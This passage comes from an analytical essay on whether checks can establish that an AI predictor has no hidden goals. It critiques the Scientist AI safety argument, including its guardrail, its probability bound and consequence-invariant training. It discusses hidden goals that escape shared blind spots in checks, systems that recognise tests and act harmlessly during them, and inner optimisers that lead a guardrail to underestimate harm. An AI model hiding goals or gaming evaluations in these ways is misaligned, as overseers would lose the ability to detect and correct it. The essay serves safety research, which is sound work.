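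### Programs that failed together

Engineers have tried a similar strategy with software, called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions do fail independently.

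Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it was accepted. They then ran all 27 on a million new cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed. Given the programs' individual failure rates, only about 130 joint failures would be expected if the programs had failed independently.

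About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a line, remembered that the angle between them could be 0° but forgot that it could be 180°. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing removes unusual faults and leaves the common ones.

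Either explanation could apply to checks for goals. If one does, the calculation above is too optimistic, because it assumed that checks miss covered goals independently. Suppose instead that 80% of the covered goals are easy to find, so that each check misses 5% of them, and 20% are hard, so that each check misses 80%. Each check still misses 20% of covered goals on average, but the chance that three checks all miss a hidden goal rises from 0.107 to 0.19. After three passes, the chance that the network has a hidden goal is 4.6%.

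The students' mistakes did not come from the specification, the document that described what the programs should do. Knight and Leveson had taken it from an earlier experiment and corrected its ambiguities. If the specification had been wrong, 27 programs that followed it perfectly would have given the same wrong answers. A definition of a goal plays the same role for a check as the specification did for those programs.

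People who measure reliability can also miss such an error. Knight and Leveson judged the 27 programs against another program that they trusted, and they acknowledged that this comparison would not reveal a fault common to all 28. Some earlier researchers had assumed that two programs were right whenever they agreed, so they could not have found shared faults. Developers face the same risk when they plant goals in networks to find out how often a check misses them. If they use the check's own definition to decide what to plant, they will plant only goals that the definition covers. In the illustrative example, each check would then appear to miss 20% of goals, and three checks together only 0.8%. The developers would put the chance that a system has a hidden goal after passing all three checks at 0.2%, when it is 2.6%.

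Knight and Leveson studied one small program and warned that their result might not extend to others. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but it may still be useful. Language models have since made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again. A developer who uses one model to write ten checks for goals should expect them to share that model's conceptual errors.

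### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers also combine different kinds of evidence that a system is safe. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an argument with two "legs". One leg is a long series of tests without a failure, and the other is a proof that the program meets its specification. The tests depend on an oracle, which decides whether each output is correct, and the proof depends on the specification. Engineers who have misunderstood what the program should do may get both the oracle and the specification wrong.

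In their model, the claim is that the program fails fewer than once in every thousand times it is needed. In one example, either leg alone leaves a 12% chance that the claim is false. If the legs were independent in the simplest sense, both together would leave 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%. The model gives 4.5%, so the second leg helps, but much less than it would if the legs were independent in that sense.

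Another example varies only whether the oracle shares the specification's mistakes. The specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the program passes every test and the proof. The chance that the claim is false is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8% if it is always wrong in those cases. An engineer who saw only the passing results could not tell which case applied.

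Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which additional favorable evidence lowers confidence. In one, confidence in the claim rises from 80.0% to 96.6% after a successful proof alone and to 99.96% after successful tests alone, but to only 96.7% after both. This happens because, in their model, a program always passes the proof if the specification is wrong, so a pass can be evidence of a wrong specification. They leave open whether real experts would hold beliefs that produce this result. Still, if a check for goals usually raises a few false alarms, an examiner who gets none should ask whether the check is working.

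### Shared methods in psychology

Psychologists have long had to decide whether agreement between tests is evidence about people or only about the tests. Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) calls a measurement reliable if very similar methods give the same result, and valid if very different methods do.

One of their examples is a 1937 study that measured hunger and thirst in animals with an activity wheel and an obstruction box. On the wheel, hunger and thirst scores correlated at 0.87, about as high as each score's correlation with itself on a repeat test (0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst). But hunger on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger in the box. The two thirst scores correlated at 0.33, slightly lower than the correlation between hunger in the box and thirst on the wheel (0.35). The wheel scores seem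 to have depended largely on how an animal behaves in a wheel. A researcher who used only a wheel would have seen consistent results and had no reason to suspect this.

Much of the evidence about goals in language models concerns reliability in this sense. Everitt and colleagues got similar rankings of models across several tasks, but always by comparing performance with ability. Slama and colleagues got nearly the same preferences from pairs and from lists, but in both cases they asked models what they preferred.

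Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring several traits by several methods. An examiner could score each network in a set for two unrelated goals, such as raising the price of copper and hoarding electricity, using both MEG and a causal-intervention test. If the two MEG scores correlated more closely with each other than the two copper scores did, MEG would be responding largely to something other than the particular goal.

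This comparison treats the definitions as different methods of measuring one trait. If the definitions describe different properties, we should expect low correlations between their measurements, and those correlations don't show that any measurement is faulty. Campbell and Fiske accept that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, written for the 65th anniversary of their paper, still lists the unclear distinction between traits and methods as an obstacle to using their approach.

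### The variety-of-evidence thesis

In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, in samples preserved in several ways, and apparently also in living bacteria. Most scientists now think mesosomes are artefacts, partly because of evidence from newer preservation methods. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this pseudorobustness, meaning that several methods agree but are not really independent.

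Agreement between checks deserves its usual weight when their results are independent, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The strengths of the evidence then multiply. In the illustrative example, passing one check favours "no hidden goal" by 1 / 0.28, or about 3.6 to 1, so passing three independent checks would favour it by 46 to 1. But the checks share a blind spot, so their results are not independent for networks that do have a hidden goal, and the correct figure is 1 / 0.107, or 9.3 to 1.

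The variety-of-evidence thesis is philosophers' name for the idea that varied evidence gives more support. Bovens and Hartmann showed that it can fail in a model where faulty instruments give random readings. Suppose an instrument has a 10% chance of being sound. A sound instrument is always right, and a faulty one reads "no goal" 20% of the time, whatever the truth. Two "no goal" readings from one such instrument favour "no goal" by 3.8 to 1, because a faulty instrument would seldom give that reading twice. One "no goal" reading from each of two separate instruments favours it by only 2.4 to 1.

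Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replied that faulty instruments may be biased rather than random. Suppose a faulty instrument has a 20% chance of being stuck on "no goal" and is otherwise stuck on "goal". A second reading from the same instrument adds nothing, so the odds stay at 1.6 to 1, while two separate instruments still give 2.4 to 1. A blind spot is much more like this case than the random one, because a definition that leaves out a goal will leave it out on every check.

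Claveau and Grenier proved in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that two favourable readings from biased instruments always give more support if the instruments' faults are completely separate than if they are completely shared. But other kinds of variety don't always help. Testing two different consequences of a hypothesis can support it less than testing one consequence twice, and partly shared faults can produce exceptions even when the instruments are probably sound. Claveau and Grenier therefore treat the thesis that varied evidence gives more support as a rule of thumb. *Variety of Evidence* (2020) defends the thesis more strongly, using a different measure of variety, but also finds that it fails in some models. An examiner who wants varied evidence therefore needs checks that go wrong for different reasons, which are harder to find than checks that look different.

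### Assumptions that different definitions share

Checks built on different definitions can still go wrong for the same reason. The table shows how three common weaknesses would affect checks that use each of the four definitions.

| Weakness | Behavioural | Utility-coherence | Internal-search | Causal-intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The examiner hasn't thought of the goal | Doesn't measure the outcome | Doesn't offer the outcome as a choice | Doesn't know what a plan for it would contain | Doesn't change the effects that matter |
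| The tests use only ordinary questions | Forecasts are honest | Choices show no preference | Activations contain no search | Answers don't adapt |
| The system recognises tests | It acts harmlessly | It states harmless preferences | It may not run the search | It ignores the changes |

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that behavioural tests and methods that examine a network's internals both assume that examiners can list possible goals and describe them well enough to test for. It recommends observing systems in realistic simulations without naming goals in advance. Examiners would then have less need for a list, but they would still have to choose what to simulate, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that people's uses of these systems keep changing.

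The effect of a shared list can be large. Suppose examiners use one list for both definitions in the illustrative example, and 5% of hidden goals are missing from it. Then at least 5% of hidden goals escape both definitions, and the chance that two checks miss a hidden goal is at least 0.072 + 0.64 × 0.05 = 0.104, barely better than the 0.107 for three checks on one definition. If the examiners instead completed the list, one definition's gap would shrink from 10% to 5%, and three checks on it would miss a hidden goal with probability 0.058. Finding the shared weakness can therefore reduce misses more than adding a definition. Knight and Leveson make a similar point about hardware designers, who look for ways all their components could fail together and change the design to prevent them.

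A system that recognises tests is harder to check, because better lists and more questions don't help if it behaves well whenever it detects a test. Reading its activations may not help either, because it may not run a harmful search during a test. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse engineering a network could reveal which outcomes it steers towards, with findings that hold when conditions change. In 2024 they described this research as in its infancy and considered behavioural methods more practical for now.

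### When a shared definition would be harmless

A developer could object that a definition's blind spots matter only if they include dangerous goals, and that nobody needs to know whether a predictor has a goal in the sense that a thermostat does. If the definition covers every goal that could do damage, the remaining misses come from imperfect checks, and repeating the checks reduces them. The probability that three checks all miss a dangerous goal would then be 0.008, and a system that passed all three would have a 0.2% chance of having one.

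The causal-intervention definition makes this objection plausible. People fear a system that keeps pursuing an outcome when they try to stop it. Such a system has to adapt when the effects of its actions change, so one that can't adapt should be easier to stop.

But a system can do a lot of damage before anyone tries to stop it. The lookup table doesn't adapt, but it hoards electricity in every situation it covers. The other definitions also miss dangerous systems. A predictor with a thousand separate rules could push up the price of copper without searching. A model that always takes money and otherwise chooses at random has a low coherence score. A goal that appears once in 10,000 questions barely changes MEG, even if the examiner asks all 10,000.

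The developer could answer that some of these systems have dangerous habits rather than goals, and that other safety tests should find those habits. That position is consistent, but it makes a no-goals verdict less useful, because the developer would also have to show that a system has no dangerous habits before concluding that it is safe. The checks for goals were not designed to detect such habits.

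The objection succeeds only if the definition covers nearly all dangerous goals. If three checks each miss 20% of the goals that the definition covers, it would have to cover about 98.6% of dangerous goals for the estimate of 0.5% to be accurate. Stegenga and Menon allow that a shared assumption does no harm if it is so well established that we can treat it as certain, as when several microscopes all depend on the wave theory of light. No definition of a goal has comparable support. Clean results from checks built on a definition can't provide that support, because the results would be the same if dangerous goals fell outside the definition. A developer would need a separate argument that every dangerous goal must have the feature the definition requires, and a single harmful system without that feature would refute it.

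## The definitions used in the Scientist AI safety argument

In the published safety argument for the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor can't cause the harms that worry them most without making many coordinated errors, and that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that makes them. LawZero's overview of the project, published a few months earlier, defines goals differently.

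### Preferences and the classifier example

In that overview, from March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another. They illustrate the definition with classifiers, programs that estimate which class something belongs to. Developers usually train a classifier with a log-likelihood score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. Fornasiere and colleagues say such a classifier isn't goal-directed, because its objective follows naturally from making observations. If the developers give one class double weight, the classifier has a preference.

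Suppose the classifier examines photographs of moles, and 30% of the moles that look a certain way are cancerous. With the standard score, its best answer for such a mole is 0.30. With double weight on cancer and a true frequency of p, its best answer is:

2p / (1 + p) = 0.6 / 1.3 = 0.46

Doctors might want this bias, but the extra 16 percentage points come from the weights, not from evidence about moles.

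This example judges a classifier by its training objective, which an examiner may not be able to recover from the network. Developers could also get an answer of 0.46 by using the standard score on a dataset that lists every cancerous mole twice. The two methods could produce identical networks, yet only one would have a preference under the definition. Fornasiere and colleagues partly allow for this when they say that a language model trained to predict human text isn't goal-directed relative to that text. Anyone who uses their definition therefore has to decide which data count as neutral evidence.

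In a footnote to *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero gives another definition, under which a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in some way. This resembles the causal-intervention definition but includes more systems. For example, if publishing a forecast of a petrol shortage would cause panic buying, an honest forecaster should take the panic into account. The consequences would then influence the forecast, even if the forecaster wanted nothing.

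### A statistical signature of aiming

In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that intentions are hard to establish, but argue that aiming can be recognised statistically. A system that aims at an outcome reliably produces it, even though unaimed behaviour would almost never do so.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained an earlier version of the definition with the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good at each turn, the chance of randomly choosing a good move 100 times in a row is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio proposed the logarithm of this chance as a score for agency, which is about 664 bits in this example and would be zero for the laws of physics.

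This is a behavioural definition, and it is close to MEG. If a player always finds the one good move among 100, a utility function that rewards good moves predicts every move. The MEG is then 100 × ln 100 = 461 nats, or 664 bits. But examiners apply MEG to a particular system, whereas Bengio and colleagues ask, without measuring any network, how many of the predictors that training could produce would reliably bring about a harmful outcome.

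### Dangerous predictors and coordinated errors

The Scientist AI's training target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from some starting beliefs and a fixed dataset. A predictor's loss measures how far its answers are from the posterior, and is zero only if they match it exactly.

The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before each answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely the event is if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the odds too much, the guardrail withholds it. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor without referring to goals. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers together raise the odds of the event by more than the designers allow. If the designers allow the odds to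 double, for example, a predictor that raises them from one in a million to three in a million is dangerous.

The argument has three steps:

1. Serious harm requires coordinated errors. The guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous predictor has to keep underestimating harm.
2. Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss. Among randomly initialised networks that are about equally far from the posterior, very few make the particular errors that a harmful plan needs.
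3. Training doesn't favour dangerous predictors, because nothing in it rewards a predictor for what its answers bring about.

Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. The guardrail would have to misjudge about 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make all of them. They stress that this is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

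That caveat matters because errors in networks often have a common cause, as did many of the errors in Knight and Leveson's programs. Suppose a predictor has learned a lot of chemistry but not that its own answers affect anything. It will give the same estimate of harm whether or not the system releases an answer, so the guardrail will release everything. This one gap then produces thousands of errors. Bengio and colleagues require training to include questions about the harm that answers could do, which should penalise this gap. This requirement is a better defence than the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which doesn't apply to errors with a common cause.

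### The bound

Bengio and colleagues group predictors into narrow bands of similar loss and prove that, at every stage of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' settings are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. In this invented example, there are only three bands:

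| Loss | Dangerous share before training | Increase during training | Dangerous share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1 in a million | 3 times | 0.3 in a million |
| Medium | 1 in a million | 20 times | 20 in a million |
| Low | 0.5 in a million | 50 times | 25 in a million |

R_shell is one in a million, from the medium band, and C_bad is 50, from the low band. The bound is therefore 50 in a million. If training always ends in the low band, the bound holds, because the true probability is 25 in a million, half the bound.

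The multiplication doesn't assume independence, because C_bad is defined as a limit on the increase. But if C_bad were a million, the bound would be 1, and no probability exceeds 1. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if the product is small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice.

The Scientist AI safety argument uses geometry to support the claim that R_shell is small. A predictor's errors on all possible questions form a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are 10,000 questions, and errors on 100 of them matter to the harmful plan. If every direction were equally likely, those 100 questions would account for 1% of the squared error on average, and the chance that they accounted for at least 10% would be below 10⁻³¹³.

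However, networks don't make errors equally in all directions. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. The predictor that skews its forecasts only when a mining company is close to bankruptcy may be such a case. If that condition appears in one training question in 10,000, even large errors on those questions would hardly change the average loss. Giving safety questions extra weight would help, but only if the designers' questions included that condition.

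### Consequence invariance as a property of training

Bengio argued in *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (2025) that consequence-invariant training gives a predictor no advantage for influencing the world. Consequence invariance therefore supports the claim that C_bad is small.

The July paper defines consequence-invariant training using symmetries, which are swaps of possible futures that leave the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. One example is exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap, it treats the swapped predictors exactly as it treated the originals. A training process that rewarded predictors for making heads more likely would not meet this definition.

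One of the paper's examples shows how the same symmetry would constrain a finished predictor. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the predictor forecasts the chance that it will move right. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling, so the predictor can steer the marker without losing accuracy. To bring the marker to +10, it could forecast 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't do this, because if it pushes the marker right from +5, it must push it left from −5, away from +10.

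But a symmetric predictor could still steer the marker by always pushing it towards 0, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Such a predictor would have a goal under the behavioural definition, because "it wants the marker near 0" predicts its forecasts very well.

In March, Fornasiere and colleagues wanted both the trained predictor and each update to it to be consequence-invariant. In July, Bengio and colleagues required this only of the training objective and the training process. They point out that a real network makes lopsided errors and almost certainly lacks the symmetry before training. They also describe the property as a specification rather than a practical test of a network's answers.

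No test of a finished network could establish that its training was consequence-invariant. Suppose two developers end up with identical networks. One trained theirs on fixed records. The other trained many networks, published their forecasts, and kept the one whose forecasts raised the price of copper most. Only the first developer's process was consequence-invariant, but every test would give the same results on both networks. An auditor would have to inspect the training code, the data and the rules for choosing between versions.

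The causal-intervention definition can also take account of how a system was made. As with the thermostat and its designers, we can ask whether training would have produced a different predictor if its forecasts were going to have different effects. Consequence-invariant training wouldn't have, so the predictor and its training together don't count as an agent that aims at those effects. The finished predictor might still adapt its answers when a question describes their effects. Consequence invariance removes a reason for training to produce this behavior, but an examiner would still have to test for it.

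Successive versions of a predictor complicate the comparison. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record the effects of one version's forecasts and include them in the data for the next. They reply that no training run rewards a predictor for shaping later data. This is true, but people's reactions to the first version can still influence the second, much as records of past clicks influenced Kenton and colleagues' content recommender. Developers might also keep the versions whose effects they liked, which would violate the requirement even if every run had met it.

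### The reply about inner optimisers

The most important objection is that a network might contain an inner optimiser with an aim of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound applies to danger from any internal cause. A predictor counts as dangerous if its guarded answers raise the odds of harm too much, whether because of an inner optimiser, ordinary errors or a mistaken theory about the data.

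Bengio and colleagues give a similar reply about goals that can't be put into words. The Scientist AI includes an Explainer, which proposes statements that could account for an answer, and the predictor assigns each statement a probability. A goal that the system can express should appear in these explanations, where people can inspect it. They concede that a network might have internal representations that no statement expresses, but argue that an optimiser using such representations would still have to make coordinated errors to cause serious harm, so the bound would cover it.

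One can decide which predictors belong in the dangerous group without settling what a goal is, which is an advantage over checking for goals. A predictor that caused the harmful event through a thousand separate rules would count as dangerous, even though it has no goal under the internal-search definition.

The reply gives weaker support for the claim that the group is small. An inner optimiser could produce thousands of coordinated errors through one mechanism, without thousands of separate accidents. Suppose that good predictors of people have to learn to plan, and that one in 1,000 of those that training produces also uses its planning to keep estimates of harm low. The probability of a dangerous predictor is then one in 1,000, and no correct upper bound can be lower. Bengio and colleagues have good reason to expect a much smaller probability, because underestimating harm raises the loss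 and nothing rewards it. But they also accept that training could accidentally favour dangerous predictors by rewarding other features they have, such as capability.

### What the argument leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes Bengio and colleagues' argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

| Source of harm | Does the argument cover it? |
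|---|---|
| Many coordinated underestimates of harm | Yes, whatever causes them |
| An inner optimiser that can't be put into words | Yes, if it needs coordinated errors |
| A goal served by a few small errors | No |
| A hazard that the posterior doesn't recognise | No |
| People misusing honest answers | No |
| An agent built around the predictor | No |
| Several predictors interacting | No, this is left to later work |

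The argument covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones. Suppose 1% of predictors make any given error. Dangerous predictors are then extremely rare if a plan needs 10,000 errors, but they make up 1% of the total if it needs only one. A predictor that raised the price of copper by shifting a few forecasts by one percentage point could have a goal under the behavioural and causal-intervention definitions, yet the argument gives no reason to think such predictors are rare.

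Many small effects can also add up without any error. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the natural logarithm of the odds of harm by 0.01, which the guardrail allows. If these increases add, the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore also assume that the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail over the whole period of use, and say that developers have to check this assumption for each system.

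The posterior also determines which predictors count as dangerous. If the dataset contains no sign that a new chemical is toxic, a predictor that helps people spread it doesn't count as dangerous, however many people it harms. In Littlewood and Wright's terms, the oracle would contain the same mistake as the specification.

The exclusion of agents matters because the July bound covers only the predictor, and a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained that software could query the predictor for which actions would probably achieve a user's goal and then choose among them. He is working on a version meant to keep similar guarantees, partly by rejecting questions when the predictor has low confidence in its answer.

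### Whether the steps share one notion of aiming

The argument uses two notions of aiming. The claims that serious harm requires coordination and that dangerous predictors are rare rely on the statistical signature, which concerns behaviour. The claim that training doesn't favour dangerous predictors relies on consequence invariance, which concerns what can influence training.

The two are connected by the assumption that a process can reliably hit a small target only if it gets some signal about how close it is. Bengio and colleagues compare a hard-to-achieve harm to a needle in a haystack, and consequence invariance removes the signal that would lead training to it. But training can hit a small target while optimizing for something else. Random networks almost never look ahead in chess, but Leela's network learned to because this helped it imitate. Underestimating harm, by contrast, makes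 a predictor less accurate, so the chess example doesn't refute the assumption. It does show that an ability won't necessarily stay rare just because training doesn't reward it directly.

All three steps also depend on the harm being hard to cause by accident. If unaimed behaviour could easily cause it, the harm wouldn't require coordination, the predictors that cause it wouldn't be rare, and training wouldn't need to favour them. Each step supports a different part of one argument, so the conclusion fails if any step fails, and the three don't count as separate confirmations that the system has no goal.

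Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor eventually will be too. This argument doesn't depend on dangerous predictors being rare, but it doesn't show that a network still far from the posterior is safe, and every real network may be that far away. Like the earlier argument, it assumes that the posterior identifies the relevant hazards.

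### Outside criticism and empirical tests

Outside critics have mostly addressed earlier versions of the proposal. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines whether anyone can enforce the condition of a different bound by Bengio and collaborators without assuming what the bound is supposed to guarantee. The same question arises for C_bad, because to show that it is small, a developer has to show that training doesn't concentrate on dangerous predictors, which is much of what the developer wanted to prove.

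A commenter on Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal argued that something equivalent to persistent goals could arise wherever a system's model of the world doesn't match reality, even if the system had no hidden goals and made no inaccurate predictions. The July argument can cover this mismatch if it is a departure from the posterior. But if the posterior has the same mismatch, the predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still have the problem.

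*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises two practical worries. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe steps that include building an agent. Training on human text might also teach it to play malicious characters. LawZero's design addresses the first worry with a guardrail that can withhold harmful plans. It addresses the second by separating facts from records of what people said in the training data, which is meant to make the system explain malicious characters instead of imitating them. Whether these measures work is an empirical question. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one component of a safe system, to be used alongside independent verification and operational controls.

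The July paper proposes several experiments but reports none. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but an unsuccessful search would not confirm it. They could also test whether membership in a stand-in for the dangerous group can be predicted from information available to the training algorithm, such as how steeply the loss changes when the algorithm adjusts the network. If it can, C_bad may be large. As with planted goals, the stand-in would represent only dangers the researchers had thought of.

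In March, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that tests of each component were under way at increasing scales. When asked in 2025 which part of the project might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the statements in the system's explanations would drift from their ordinary meanings. He suggested testing for this by comparing their meanings with those an ordinary language model gives them. If the predictor came to use "harm" in a narrower sense than people do, the guardrail could release dangerous answers without any sign of a problem in the explanations.

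## Whether one definition is the right one, and how to combine several

LawZero's researchers have defined goals in at least three ways while describing a single design. If only one definition is correct, some of their statements need correcting, but if several are equally good, they only need to state which one they are using.

### Goals relative to a frame of reference

Besides giving counterexamples, Rajcic and Søgaard argue more generally that no score measures goal-directedness objectively. If observers may ascribe whatever goals help them predict behaviour, as Dennett holds, two observers in different circumstances can ascribe different goals to the same system and both be right. Anyone who accepts this but claims to have measured the system's real goal is assuming that it has a single one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same doubt about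 language models. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable first guesses at an animal's goals, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts to reach it. They argue that an observer must make a choice before applying each condition:

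- Boundary: a person using a stick could end at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
- Origin of actions: the answer depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal graph.
- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C perfectly fits the goal of setting it to 20 °C, so the observer needs a principle for dismissing such goals.
- Adaptation: a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is always changing if the observer looks at the outputs, and never changing if the observer looks at the rule.

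Abel and colleagues call these four choices a reference frame. On their view, saying that a predictor has no goals is like saying that a train passenger isn't moving, which is true relative to the seat but false relative to the track.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that defining agency relative to a framework makes it a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. But once examiners have chosen an outcome, a set of questions and a baseline, they can't change a predictor's score by looking at it differently, just as a train passenger's speed relative to the track is the same whoever measures it. Rajcic and Søgaard have a good case that no score is independent of a framework, but that doesn't make scores arbitrary. They accept such measures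 as practical tools if examiners state the assumptions behind them. They also warn that when examiners fail to detect something, their framework may be inadequate. Examiners who conclude that a system has no goals therefore have to state the framework they used.

### Goals as internal causes

Realists about goals hold that a goal is an internal state that causes a system's actions, and that behaviour is only evidence of that state. On this view, a verdict that a system has no goals is true or false whatever frame the examiner uses, and good behaviour alone can't establish it.

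Kagan and colleagues note that the best player at a poker table may lose because of bad cards, so the result doesn't show how well the player can play. Arghal and colleagues add that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as systems become more capable. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people can hardly understand an AI system without knowing its goals and its models of the world.

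Some of the best recent evidence for realism comes from Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They looked for a state that a model forms before it acts, can carry out in different ways, and keeps while it acts. They tested a language model for programming on 253 lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. In 122 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text, they found a representation of the next task. They could turn this representation into a matching description about 90% of the time, three word fragments before the model began the code for that task. When they copied the representation into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same task with different code. When they changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the task list, the model switched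 to the substituted task in about 94% of cases.

These tasks came from the prompt, so the experiment shows how a model keeps track of an assignment, not that it wants anything of its own. A predictor that models a programmer might need the same machinery. The network also doesn't maintain the state just by passing it from one word fragment to the next. It has 64 layers, and the task becomes readable only after layer 40. Each pass uses up a layer, so the network could pass the state on at most 24 times, yet the representation often lasted for more than 30 fragments. Sen Sharma and colleagues found evidence that the model instead keeps rereading the list and working out what remains to be done. Realists also have to choose a definition, because the researchers accept that this counts as a goal if a goal is an explicit representation that causes behaviour, but not if it has to be a single state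 that the system maintains throughout.

The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that a system's internal objective may be a poor guide to what the system does. Its example is a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible operation plans, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Someone examining the system would find a search with the objective of avoiding lawsuits, but the chosen plan also depends on what the language model tends to suggest. With an enormous number of suggestions, the system would pick plans that exploit errors in the estimates, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. The essay argues that even then it would not start blackmailing the hospital to prevent surgery.

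This objection makes it harder to predict a scheme from an objective, but the planner could still harm patients by leaving them untreated. Realists can reply that the planner's goal lies in both parts together. To find that goal, though, an examiner has to study what the parts jointly produce, which means studying behaviour again.

Under realism, a no-goals verdict would be much easier to reach if researchers could find an internal feature that every agent needs. Kagan and colleagues propose that an agent's rules for transforming information must change as a result of its own past activity. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes the aim of building a "completely non-agentic" AI without memory or internal state. With frozen weights, such a predictor would apparently fail Kagan and colleagues' condition, so it could not be an agent. But the lookup table hoards electricity even though it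 also fails this condition.

### Choosing a definition by the harm it predicts

Other researchers start from the argument that a capable system with almost any goal will try to stay switched on and gain resources, and they define a goal as whatever property makes that argument work. If no property does, the argument fails, which would be worth knowing. Critics reply that the argument already relies on the everyday idea that a system with a goal does what helps it reach that goal, so studying the argument only leads back to that idea. This objection matters less to someone examining a particular predictor, who can start from a particular harm instead of the general argument.

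The causal-intervention definition suits people who fear that a system will work around attempts to stop it. The behavioural definition is better for people who fear that a system's forecasts will steadily push up a price, because it also covers a thousand separate rules with that effect. People worried about harmful plans that no one has seen before have good reason to look for internal search, which can produce new actions in new situations. Utility coherence matters most when people let a system make trade-offs for them.

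A no-goals verdict then means that the system has no goals of the kind that would cause the harm in question. The main weakness of this view is that the verdict no longer applies when the system is put to a different use. Suppose examiners clear a predictor for forecasting rainfall, and a company later uses it to judge whether an AI agent's code is dangerous. Evidence that the predictor doesn't skew rainfall forecasts is little help in judging whether it would underestimate the danger of the code.

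Examiners can deal with this by stating the intended use and testing again when it changes. This view seems the most useful of the three for safety decisions. It gives a reason to choose one frame over another, a choice that Abel and colleagues leave open. It also lets examiners use evidence about internal states when those states help predict harm.

### Rules for combining definitions

Developers who fear several harms will need several definitions, a check for each, and a rule for handling conflicting results. The strictest rule is to pass a system only if no check finds a goal. The most lenient is to reject it only if every check finds one.

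Suppose there is one check for each of the four definitions. Each check wrongly flags 10% of harmless systems and misses 28% of hidden goals, and the checks make these errors independently. The chance that at least one check flags a harmless system is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

| Developers reject a system if | Harmless systems rejected | Hidden goals missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one check finds a goal | 34% | 0.6% |
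| At least two checks do | 5% | 7% |
| At least three checks do | 0.4% | 31% |
| All four checks do | 0.01% | 73% |

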